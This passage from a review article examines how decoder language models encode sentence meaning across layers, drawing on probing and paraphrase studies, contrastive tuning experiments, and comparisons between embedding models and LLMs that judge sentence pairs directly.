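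At layer 11, keeping 16 well-chosen numbers out of 4,096 raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.58. At GPT-2 large's last layer, the same kind of projection raised it from 0.31 to 0.57. Earlier work had found that all cosines in GPT-2's last layer were close to 1, so this result supports Timkey and van Schijndel's view that the problem lies largely in the similarity measure.

Even so, 0.58 is only about what averaged word vectors score on STS-B, and LLaMA-2 7B scores about 0.75 with a one-word prompt and no training. Nikolaev and Padó describe their results as a lower bound on the information in the vectors. RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder, scored 0.77 with the same method.

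The low scores between layers 17 and 32 may be partly due to how the probe was trained. With 4,096 rows, $M$ could have been the identity matrix, which would have left the correlation at layer 23 at 0.36, but the trained matrix scored 0.30. STS-B has only 7,249 pairs outside its test set, which is very few for training 16.8 million weights. The readout is also unclear, because the method section describes last-token vectors for decoders, while the caption of the results table describes averaged tokens.

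The researchers also trained projections to place a sentence closer to one that it entails than to one that it contradicts. Guessing would give 50%. The best decoder results were 93% on SNLI and 91% on MNLI, a more varied dataset, but only 70% on ANLI, an adversarial one. Encoders already scored about 93% on SNLI in their lower layers, which follow few steps that combine information across words. Since such datasets often contain words that give the answer away, a model may be able to score highly without encoding much sentence meaning.

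### Paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues studied meaning without training a new distance for each layer. They began with about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, covering 96 part-of-speech patterns. For each sentence, they had ChatGPT write a paraphrase with a different structure, and they dropped pairs whose word overlap was 0.65 or more. One pair is:

- Original: "We must carefully observe the rules"
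- Paraphrase: "The rules must be followed with care"

They also gave each sentence a syntax twin, a sentence with the same part-of-speech pattern but an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars". Twins shared about 10% of their words on average. The main model was DeepSeek-V3, an open decoder with 671 billion parameters, and they repeated the experiments on Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

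To compare originals with paraphrases, they looked at each sentence's neighbors. Suppose the original sentence closest to the anchor is one about a van hitting a bus. If the paraphrases have the same arrangement, the paraphrase about the van should also be close to the paraphrase of the anchor. Let $n_X(i)$ be the nearest neighbor of sentence $i$ among the originals, and let $r^P_{i,j}$ be the rank of paraphrase $j$ among the neighbors of paraphrase $i$. With $n_P$ and $r^X$ defined the other way round, the similarity over $N$ sentences is

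$$1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_i r^P_{i,\,n_X(i)} + \sum_i r^X_{i,\,n_P(i)}\right)$$

With 2,000 sentences, unrelated arrangements give an average rank of about 1,000 and a similarity of 0. If nearest neighbors always match, the similarity is 0.999. A similarity of 0.7 means an average rank of 300, so a high score can reflect fairly loose agreement.

Paraphrase similarity in DeepSeek-V3 was low in the early layers and high from the middle layers until a clear drop at the last layer. Similarity between syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers kept the token order.

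The vectors represent the last six tokens of each sentence for the syntax twins, but only the last three for the paraphrases. In the example about the car and the truck, the last three would be *the blue truck* for the anchor and *a red car* for its paraphrase. Attention lets the states at these tokens include information from earlier words, but in the first layers they mostly reflect the tokens themselves. The low similarity in early layers may therefore come partly from comparing different final words.

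Acevedo and colleagues combined the states of these tokens by joining them end to end or by averaging them. Joining keeps their order, so *the blue truck* lines up with *the old cat* in a syntax twin, article with article and noun with noun. Averaging blurs this order, which lowered syntax similarity but left it above 0.4. Paraphrases often express the same content in a different order, so joining lines up words that don't correspond. Averaging reduces this problem and raised paraphrase similarity.

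Last-token vectors showed similar patterns in informal tests, but with a weaker signal. Acevedo and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found these vectors to be a poorer version of averaged or joined ones. The last token can draw on the whole sentence, but its state evidently omits some of what the neighboring states represent.

### Removing the semantic centroid

The central experiment tests whether a sentence shares a direction in the vector space with its translations. Each sentence's semantic centroid, $T$, averages the vectors of six translations (Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish) and leaves out the English original and its paraphrase. Acevedo and colleagues removed the part of the sentence vector $X$ that points along $T$:

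$$X \rightarrow X - \frac{X \cdot T}{\|T\|^2}\,T$$

If $X$ is (3, 4) and $T$ is (2, 0), the result is (0, 4). They did the same to the paraphrase.

Subtracting $T$ itself would have distorted the comparison. If neither the sentence nor the paraphrase had any component along $T$, subtraction would add $-T$ to both and make them look alike. When the researchers tried this with Spanish translations, it created a strong false similarity.

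Removing the projection onto a sentence's matching centroid sharply reduced paraphrase similarity, mostly in the middle layers. Removing the projection onto an unrelated sentence's centroid reduced it less. All the vectors may share a common direction, and removing any centroid would remove part of it, so only the extra reduction from the matching centroid is specific to the sentence. Using more than four languages made little further difference.

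The translations largely rule out shared English words as the explanation, since an English sentence and its Arabic or Chinese translation have almost no word forms in common. But they do share word meanings: the Spanish and German translations of the anchor would also contain words for *red*, *car*, *hit*, *blue* and *truck*. A model that mapped each word to a language-independent concept and averaged them could produce the same result without recording which vehicle was red.

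A second measure compares each sentence with its own paraphrase more directly. The researchers centred the vectors, ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity to each original, and counted how often the correct one was in the top three. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

| Removed from the sentence vector | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
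| Its semantic centroid | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Another sentence's semantic centroid | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Its syntactic centroid | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

In both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-7B, the plain cosine between sentence vectors matched most sentences to their paraphrases without a trained probe, so meaning does affect the cosine. Each vector averages only three tokens, and centring removes the direction that all sentences share, which may explain why this method works better than ordinary mean pooling.

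The experiment shows that a sentence, its paraphrase and its translations share a direction, but the fall from 0.85 to 0.66 does not measure how much meaning the centroid contains. The researchers choose the direction to remove separately for each sentence, and it points toward the correct paraphrase. Removing it therefore lowers the cosine with the correct answer but leaves the cosines with the wrong answers mostly unchanged. The mismatched control has no such effect. Each figure in the table is also the best over all layers, so the rows may come from different layers, and the researchers ran each test only once.

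### The asymmetry between syntax and meaning

Acevedo and colleagues also removed syntactic centroids, which average sentences that share a part-of-speech pattern. This clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, though less than removing semantic centroids did. Removing semantic centroids had little effect on the similarity between syntax twins, about the same as removing centroids from unrelated sentences.

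The subtraction experiments suggest that syntax is represented largely independently of meaning, while meaning depends partly on syntax. For example, removing a sentence's structure could also remove information about whether a noun comes before or after the verb, which can affect who did what to whom.

The paraphrase rankings complicate this explanation. Removing the syntactic centroid raised the success rate in all three models, from 0.85 to 0.90 in DeepSeek-V3. If the removal had destroyed much of the meaning, the success rate should have fallen. One possible reason for the difference, which Acevedo and colleagues did not test, is that ChatGPT reworded sentences with the same structure in similar ways, for instance by turning many active sentences into passives. Sentences that were neighbors because of their structure would then have paraphrases that were neighbors for the same reason,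 and removing syntax would lower the neighbor-based similarity without removing any meaning.

A linear classifier for the 96 patterns showed a similar separation. In DeepSeek-V3, its accuracy stayed at 0.85 after the semantic centroid was removed but fell to 0.10 after the syntactic one was removed. As with the paraphrases, the second subtraction removes information about the correct answer, so part of this drop is built into the test.

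Together, the two centroids accounted for at most about 40% of a centred vector's squared length in the middle layers. The rest may include more complex aspects of syntax and meaning, or other information. Across training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the syntactic share peaked very early, at up to about half the squared length, and the semantic share built up later.

### The missing distractors

None of these experiments includes lexical distractors. The correct paraphrase of the anchor has to be picked out from about 2,000 sentences on mostly different subjects, so a vector that encoded only *car*, *truck* and *collision* would probably be enough to identify it. Denning and colleagues found that swapping the people in a sentence usually moved its vector less than rewriting the sentence in the passive did. That result is compatible with high paraphrase similarity in DeepSeek-V3, because the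 two studies compared the paraphrase with different alternatives.

Adding distractors to the neighbor-based measure would not show whether a model encodes who did what. If it did not, the anchor's nearest neighbor would be its distractor, and the nearest neighbor of the anchor's paraphrase would be the distractor's paraphrase, so the two arrangements would match perfectly. A better test would also translate the distractor and check whether the anchor's vector lies closer to its own semantic centroid than to the distractor's. To pass, the vector would have to encode more than a set of concepts.

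Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) also averaged over paraphrases in *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning*, which used embeddings from language models, including decoders, to predict brain responses to sentences. They replaced each sentence's embedding with an average over up to 70 paraphrases. With five or fewer paraphrases, the predictions were worse than with the original sentence, but they improved as the number grew and sometimes surpassed the original's.

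The improvement suggests that averaging strengthens the content the paraphrases share. But in most cases the original sentence still gave better predictions, which Saha and colleagues attribute to a part of the brain response that depends on exact wording. The paraphrases were all in the same language and could repeat important words, so they provide weaker evidence against word matching than the translations do.

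### The dispute over middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) also argue that intermediate layers give the best embeddings. They scored every layer of several models, including the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks from MTEB. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

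They connect this to a dip in what they call prompt entropy, which measures how widely a text's token states spread out. For a matrix $Z$ with one token state per row, let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, scaled to add up to 1. The entropy in its usual form is

$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The entropy is $\log 7$, or 1.95, for seven states of equal length at right angles to each other, and 0 if they all point the same way. In Pythia, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers, and Skean and colleagues suggest that the model discards unneeded detail there while keeping what matters.

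Rizwan and colleagues found the same dip in entropy, but the layers around it gave weak embeddings in their tests. Scores improved only after entropy began to rise again. One embedding model, in which all tokens can attend to each other, had a similar drop in scores although its entropy stayed roughly constant, so low entropy cannot be the only cause of the low scores.

The entropy dip may come from one very long state rather than from compression of the sentence. If the first of the seven states is 100 times as long as the others, as can happen with an attention sink, its eigenvalue is 99.9% of the total and the entropy falls to about 0.006, even if the other six states are as varied as before.

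The three studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In all of them, the last layer is often not the best. Acevedo and colleagues found that similarity stayed high well beyond the middle of DeepSeek-V3, which is consistent with the late peaks that Rizwan and colleagues report. The conflict concerns whether the middle layers themselves are good or poor. Researchers have tested several possible causes, at least in part:

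| Possible cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens pooled | Mean pooling and last-token pooling on the same triplets | Mean pooling often dipped, while last-token pooling stayed level or rose slowly |
| Similarity measure | Direct comparison of vectors and trained classifiers | Both showed a dip |
| Distractors | Look-alike triplets and ordinary benchmarks | Both showed a dip |
| Type of task | Six kinds of MTEB task | No dip in clustering or reranking |
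| Model | The same paraphrase experiment on three decoders | Only Gemma 3 12B showed a dip after its peak |

The dip can therefore occur without distractors or cosine similarity. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference from Skean and colleagues' results, because their three task types included the two that showed no dip in the later study. But both studies included classification, so the choice of tasks cannot explain the whole difference.

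Acevedo and colleagues also, in effect, rank neighbors by cosine, with extreme values clipped, because they scale the vectors to length one before measuring distances. They note that shifting all vectors by the same amount would not change their distance ranks, but a shift applied before the scaling can change them.

The choice of tokens to average is a more promising explanation for the dip in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues averaged all tokens, including the first, which may have an oversized state in those layers. For paraphrases, Acevedo and colleagues used only the last three tokens and limited extreme values, so the first token could hardly affect their vectors. Averaging can explain a dip in sentence embeddings, but it can't explain why the probes for token identity and word sense also did worst in the middle layers, because those probes read one token at a time. None of the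 three studies made the decisive comparison, which would use all tokens, all tokens except the first, and the last three tokens on the same sentences.

The results depend on the model. Gemma 3 12B is the only decoder that both groups tested, and their findings for it are similar. In the paraphrase experiment, its similarity peaked at a much earlier layer than in the other two models, then fell to its lowest value across all layers. It was also much worse at finding the correct paraphrase, scoring 0.55 against 0.85 and 0.91 for the other two. The drop in similarity appeared even though the average included only the last three tokens, so the first token's state did not directly cause it.

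The older results from Nikolaev and Padó vary even more. With 16 numbers kept, the Llama reproduction did best at about a third of its depth and poorly from about 60% to 90%. OPT-30B, another decoder, had a local peak at 50–58% of its depth, where Rizwan and colleagues found their dip, but did best at the last layer. *When Models Know More Than They Say* cites work on BERT to warn that apparent differences between layers can be artefacts of word position and training. There may be no single depth at which decoders represent meaning best, so anyone choosing a layer for embeddings should test the particular model with the readout they plan to use.

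## What training for similarity adds to a pretrained decoder

Most of the vectors discussed so far came from decoders trained only to predict text. The embedding models that lead current benchmarks have also had contrastive training, and their cosine similarities agree much better with human similarity ratings. The pretrained model may already have encoded what sentences mean, with the extra training only making the cosine reflect it, or it may have learned much of what it encodes about meaning from the extra training.

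### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training uses the same form of loss as next-token training, but the match is the embedding of another text, such as the answer to a question, instead of a token's output vector. Let $h$ be the embedding of one text, $h^+$ that of its match, and $h_1^-, \dots, h_N^-$ those of texts that do not match. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, give the usual loss as

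$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(h,\,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is a similarity score, usually the cosine. The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that sets how strongly the closest non-matches dominate the loss.

The three invented embeddings from the beginning show what this loss rewards. The anchor, "A red car hit the blue truck", has a cosine of 0.80 with its paraphrase and 0.98 with the distractor, "A blue car hit the red truck". Suppose an unrelated sentence has a cosine of 0.30 with the anchor and $\tau$ is 0.1.

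| Non-matching sentences | Fraction inside the logarithm | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence only | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Unrelated sentence and distractor | 0.142 | 1.95 |

With only the unrelated sentence, the loss is already close to zero, so training would barely change the vectors even though the distractor ranks above the paraphrase. Adding the distractor makes the loss large, and training can then reduce it by enlarging the third number in each vector, which records which vehicle is red.

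Random non-matches do little to teach a model who did what to whom. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) used the other texts in each batch of 4,096 as non-matches in a first stage, then added harder ones in a second. Even tuned models often fail when a distractor only rearranges the anchor's words, which may be partly because their training data has too few such distractors.

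Two versions of SGPT, which according to Nie and colleagues differ only in their training data, illustrate how much that data matters. One was trained on sentence pairs with entailment labels, and the other on search queries with matching passages. The cosine between "I like apples" and "I dislike apples" was 0.42 in the first and 0.82 in the second. This is a single pair, and the two models' cosines may have different scales, but the difference makes sense because a search for opinions about apples should find both sentences, while neither sentence entails the other.

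### Removing the causal mask

Contrastive training does not require changing the attention mask. SGPT (2022) and E5-Mistral (2024) both kept causal attention. LLM2Vec (2024) removes the causal mask and then trains the model in two steps. The first is masked next-token prediction, in which the model learns to recover hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The model predicts each hidden token using the output at the position before it, as in ordinary next-token training. The second step is contrastive training.

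Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, measured how each step affects word meaning. Using five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", they trained a probe to predict a property of a particular word from one word's last-layer vector. The table shows how often the probe correctly predicted whether the subject was animate, for a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model.

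| Word that supplies the vector | Original causal model | Mask removed, masked prediction | Plus unsupervised contrastive training | Plus supervised contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First *the* | 54.7% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Subject | 100.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Verb | 99.4% | 91.6% | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| Second *the* | 99.6% | 82.6% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Object | 94.3% | 76.6% | 95.7% | 99.3% |

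In the causal model, the opening *the* cannot draw on the subject, so the probe does little better than guessing. Removing the mask fixes this but weakens the information about earlier words in later words' representations. Contrastive training then restores most of that information. With random labels, the probes stay near 50%, so memorization does not explain the high scores.

Word concreteness ratings showed a similar pattern. In Llama 2 7B, the probe's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.78 to 0.46 after the mask was removed, then rose to 0.75 with unsupervised contrastive training and 0.80 with supervised training. Here, training mostly reversed the loss from removing the mask and added little beyond the original model's 0.78.

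The unsupervised version matches each text with an altered view of itself, so its training data contain no labeled pairs of different wordings with the same meaning. The recovered information must therefore have come largely from pretraining. But the properties belong to single words, so these results do not show that a pretrained decoder also has a ready-made representation of who questioned whom.

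Feng and colleagues also tested whether a word such as *bank* has the same sense in two sentences. In the smaller model, supervised contrastive training raised accuracy from 57.5% to 65.0% when the probe received only the cosine between the word's two vectors. When the probe received both complete vectors, accuracy barely changed, from 57.9% to 57.1%. This pattern would be expected if training made existing information easier to detect with the cosine. However, both accuracies improved in Llama 2 7B. With only 280 test pairs, each accuracy also has a standard error of about three percentage points.

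Better embeddings did not require lower anisotropy. Supervised contrastive training gave the smaller model the highest average cosine between random words, but this version generally did best on the probing tasks.

### Was the meaning already there?

Pretraining may involve trillions of tokens, while tuning is brief. Some argue from this difference that if tuning produces good sentence embeddings, the model must already have encoded what sentences mean, and tuning only reveals it.

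Okada and colleagues found that tuning can work quickly. They took Sarashina2.2, a decoder with about a billion parameters trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens of Japanese and English text, removed its causal mask and began contrastive training. Within 100 steps, its rank correlation on the STS-B validation set rose from 0.39 to 0.84. At 4,096 pairs per step, that took about 410,000 pairs, which is less than 1% of the 44 million in the first stage and probably too few for a model to learn English from.

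The starting score makes the gain look larger than it was. Okada and colleagues measured 0.39 immediately after removing the mask, without masked next-token prediction to help the model adjust, so some of the rise may be recovery from that change. Mean pooling can also understate what an untuned decoder encodes, since a one-word prompt alone gets LLaMA-2 7B to about 0.75.

A stronger test is to give the same tuning to a model with much less pretraining. For each language and model size, Okada and colleagues compared three models:

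- An encoder with new random weights, which learned to fill in masked tokens
- A decoder with new random weights, which learned to predict the next token from the same text
- The corresponding Sarashina2.2 decoder, with its 10 trillion tokens of pretraining

The new models were trained on about 10 billion tokens at the 0.5-billion-parameter size and 20 billion at the larger size. They had the same tokenizer and almost the same number of parameters. All three models were then given the same contrastive training, with mean pooling and no causal mask. The English training used about 44 million loosely matched pairs and 1.1 million supervised examples. The table gives the models' average STS scores.

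| Language and size | New encoder | New decoder | Sarashina2.2 decoder | Gap between decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5B | 80.6 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 5.8 |
| Japanese, 1B | 81.6 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 4.0 |
| English, 0.5B | 76.0 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 4.8 |
| English, 1B | 76.7 | 75.5 | 79.8 | 4.3 |

In English at the larger size, the new decoder reached 95% of Sarashina2.2's score. Sarashina2.2 scored only 4.3 points higher after pretraining on 500 times as much text. The text ratio is smaller for English alone because Sarashina2.2 also learned from Japanese. The first 100 tuning steps added 45 points on STS-B. The two gains come from different test sets, so they aren't exact shares of one score, but tuning clearly affected the cosine far more than the last 99.8% of pretraining did.

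A decoder pretrained on little text did nearly as well, so most of an STS score doesn't require trillions of tokens or the knowledge gained from them. This weakens the argument that good embeddings after tuning reveal what a large model had already learned. But we can't credit the new decoder's 75.5 to tuning alone, because a model can learn a lot about English from twenty billion tokens, and a good average of ordinary word vectors already reaches 72 on STS-B. We would need to compare it with a decoder trained contrastively from random weights. If that decoder also scored about 75, tuning would be enough to explain the result, while a much lower score would mean that even modest pretraining supplies something essential.

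Other comparisons also suggest that the amount of pretraining affects STS only modestly. Among English decoders with about half a billion parameters, scores after tuning ranged only from 0.84 to 0.88, although pretraining ranged from 10 billion to 18 trillion tokens. Across all types of embedding task, a model pretrained on 100 billion tokens did about as well as one pretrained on 18 trillion, so text quality probably matters too.

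STS may understate what large-scale pretraining adds. Okada and colleagues also trained the models on individual language tasks before any contrastive training, with the decoders' causal masks still in place. The larger English decoders differed much more on these tasks than on STS.

| Task | New decoder | Sarashina2.2 decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 76.2 | 90.2 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 75.4 | 87.6 |
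| Commonsense questions (chance 20) | 31.5 | 73.6 |

The gap in sentence similarity is 14 points here, compared with about 4 on the STS average for embeddings. In this test the model processes both sentences together, so it may use knowledge that two separately pooled vectors leave out. The amount of training could also explain the difference. STS-B has at most a few thousand training pairs, so the result depends more on pretraining than it does when the model is also trained on 45 million contrastive examples.

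The encoder outscored the matched decoder on STS in all four comparisons, by 1.3 to 2.9 points, so decoder-based embeddings do not seem to owe their success to next-token prediction being a better pretraining objective. Okada and colleagues attribute that success mainly to large-scale pretraining. The gap does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because their encoder and decoder also differ in details of the attention layers and only the decoder had to adapt to a new mask.

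Tuning also fits a model to one pooling method. When Okada and colleagues switched the tuned Sarashina2.2 decoder from mean pooling to last-token pooling, its English STS score fell from 79.8 to 36.0.

### Key words in the embedding

To see what an embedding represents, Nie and colleagues passed it through the decoder's output layer, as if predicting the next token, and listed the highest-scoring tokens. The tokens for "What diseases are parrots prone to?" included *disease*, *birds* and *suscept*, the beginning of *susceptible*.

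They found this pattern in eight embedding methods built on decoders, six with contrastive training and two with only a one-word prompt. Pooled states from the original models more often gave tokens such as *and* and *the*. The difference lay mainly in one direction, the first principal component, which accounts for more of the embeddings than any other. Tuning greatly reduced this component in most models. Shifting the original model's embeddings by a fixed amount along the same direction, much as centring does, also brought key words to the top.

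Nie and colleagues conclude that the original embeddings were already aligned with key words, but that the dominant direction hid this alignment. This supports the view that tuning reveals existing information, but only for key words. They acknowledge that changing this one direction does not perform as well as contrastive training, so the rest of the training must also contribute.

The key words suggest that the embeddings encode topic more than exact wording. They included *birds* for the question about parrots and *Nintendo* for a sentence about a Game Boy Advance game, though neither word appeared in the text. Embeddings that encoded only wording would not be expected to favor these words. But a list of topic words would fit the anchor and the distractor equally well.

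But a list of top words does not show everything in the vector. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the embedding has dimensions, so the scores for all tokens together normally determine the embedding exactly. Information about which vehicle is red could be spread over thousands of small differences in those scores. Nie and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that embeddings contain information beyond the top tokens. When they replaced each document's embedding with scores for its top 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and matched these with an expanded list of query words, LLM2Vec's retrieval scores on four datasets fell by 15% to 24%.

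The key words also change with the instruction. Nie and colleagues gave LLM2Vec three sentences:

- "I really enjoyed the movie last night."
- "I didn't enjoy the movie last night at all."
- "I had a great time watching the film this afternoon."

The two sentences about last night have a Jaccard overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for the two positive sentences. Without an instruction, the top tokens were mostly about movies. The cosine was 0.82 for the pair about last night and 0.72 for the positive pair. With an instruction to classify the emotion, the top tokens included *joy* for the positive sentences and *sad* for the negative one. The cosine fell to 0.81 for the pair about last night and rose to 0.83 for the positive pair, making the positive pair slightly more similar. The model could evidently represent the difference in feeling, but the default embedding gave it little weight.

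### Rewording the test items

If tuned embeddings mainly reflect wording, rewording the test sentences should lower their scores. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used Gemma 3 27B to paraphrase the texts in 20 benchmark datasets, with six random seeds, and compared embedding models' scores on the original and paraphrased versions. Averaged over the models, scores fell on 18 of the 20 datasets. The table shows the averages for the nine English STS datasets.

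| Embedding model | Original sentences | Paraphrased sentences |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 80.4 | 75.4 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 69.3 | 67.6 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84.4 | 79.3 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.9 | 79.9 |

Frank and Afli suggest that high benchmark scores may partly depend on shortcuts in the wording. The drop did not shrink with model size, as the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model lost 4.2 points and the 8-billion-parameter one lost 5.0.

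The drops are small, however, compared with the amount of rewording. The word-level edit distance between originals and paraphrases averaged about 80% of the longer sentence's length, yet the models kept 94% to 98% of their STS scores. An embedding that depended entirely on exact words might lose much more, depending on how the rewording changed the word overlap within each pair. For example, Gemma could replace *man* with *individual* in both sentences and leave their overlap unchanged. Word-overlap scores for the paraphrased pairs would show how much the overlap changed, but the paper does not report them.

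Changes in meaning probably explain part of the drop. Gemma rated the similarity between original STS sentences and their paraphrases at 4.26 out of 5 on average, and three other language models gave averages from 4.22 to 4.68. The human ratings used for scoring still referred to the original sentences, so even a perfect embedding model would have agreed with them less after paraphrasing. One way to estimate this loss would be to have a language model rate the paraphrased pairs directly and measure how far its agreement with the human ratings falls.

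### Asking a language model directly

A language model prompted with two sentences can compare them directly, while an embedding model processes each one separately. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, August 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten language models on the same test items. For STS, the language models rated each pair on the dataset's own scale.

| Task | Best embedding model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
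|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS, average of ten datasets | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 84.9 |
| Entailment (RTE3) | 85.7 | 95.4 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 99.8 | 82.2 | 99.6 | 84.6 |
| Finding answers to French questions | 72.0 | 92.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |

On STS, the best embedding model and the best language model were statistically tied. The language model compared the sentences directly but gained no advantage, so there is little sign that tuned vectors omit information that would improve agreement with these ratings. Embedding models may also have learned the raters' habits from similar training data. The best embedding score on SICK-R, a set of short sentence pairs, was 91.1, against 86.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did better on news articles, scoring 73.6 against 69.5.

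The entailment result is different because entailment can hold in only one direction, while cosine similarity is the same in both. Cosine similarity therefore cannot represent the direction of entailment, whatever the vectors contain, and the ten-point gap shows a limit of this measure at least as much as a shortcoming of the embeddings. A classifier that received the two vectors in order might recover some of the directional information. In the French retrieval task, the language models had another advantage because they could process the question together with the whole collection of documents.

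Asking a model directly does not reveal everything it knows either. In tests by Frank and Afli, Gemma 3's similarity ratings had an average correlation (×100) with human ratings of 83 at 27 billion parameters, but only 73 at 4 billion and 33 at 1 billion. The Qwen3 embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 81 on the same English datasets. A small model with contrastive training can therefore produce useful similarity scores even when a somewhat larger model without it cannot state a reliable rating.

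The evaluation setup can matter as much as the choice of model. E5-Mistral averaged 81.5 on STS in Frank and Afli's evaluation but only 49.8 in El Assadi and colleagues'. The two evaluations used many of the same datasets, so differences in the test sentences are unlikely to explain most of the gap. One possible cause is a mismatch in pooling or prompt, since the wrong pooling rule lowered Sarashina2.2's score by even more.

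None of these comparisons uses the same weights both to produce embeddings and to judge pairs directly. The two Qwen models come closest. The embedding model did better on STS and the language model did better on entailment, but the models differ in generation and size as well as training. To measure what pooling hides, researchers would need to tune one copy of a pretrained decoder to produce embeddings and another to judge pairs directly, using the same training pairs for both.
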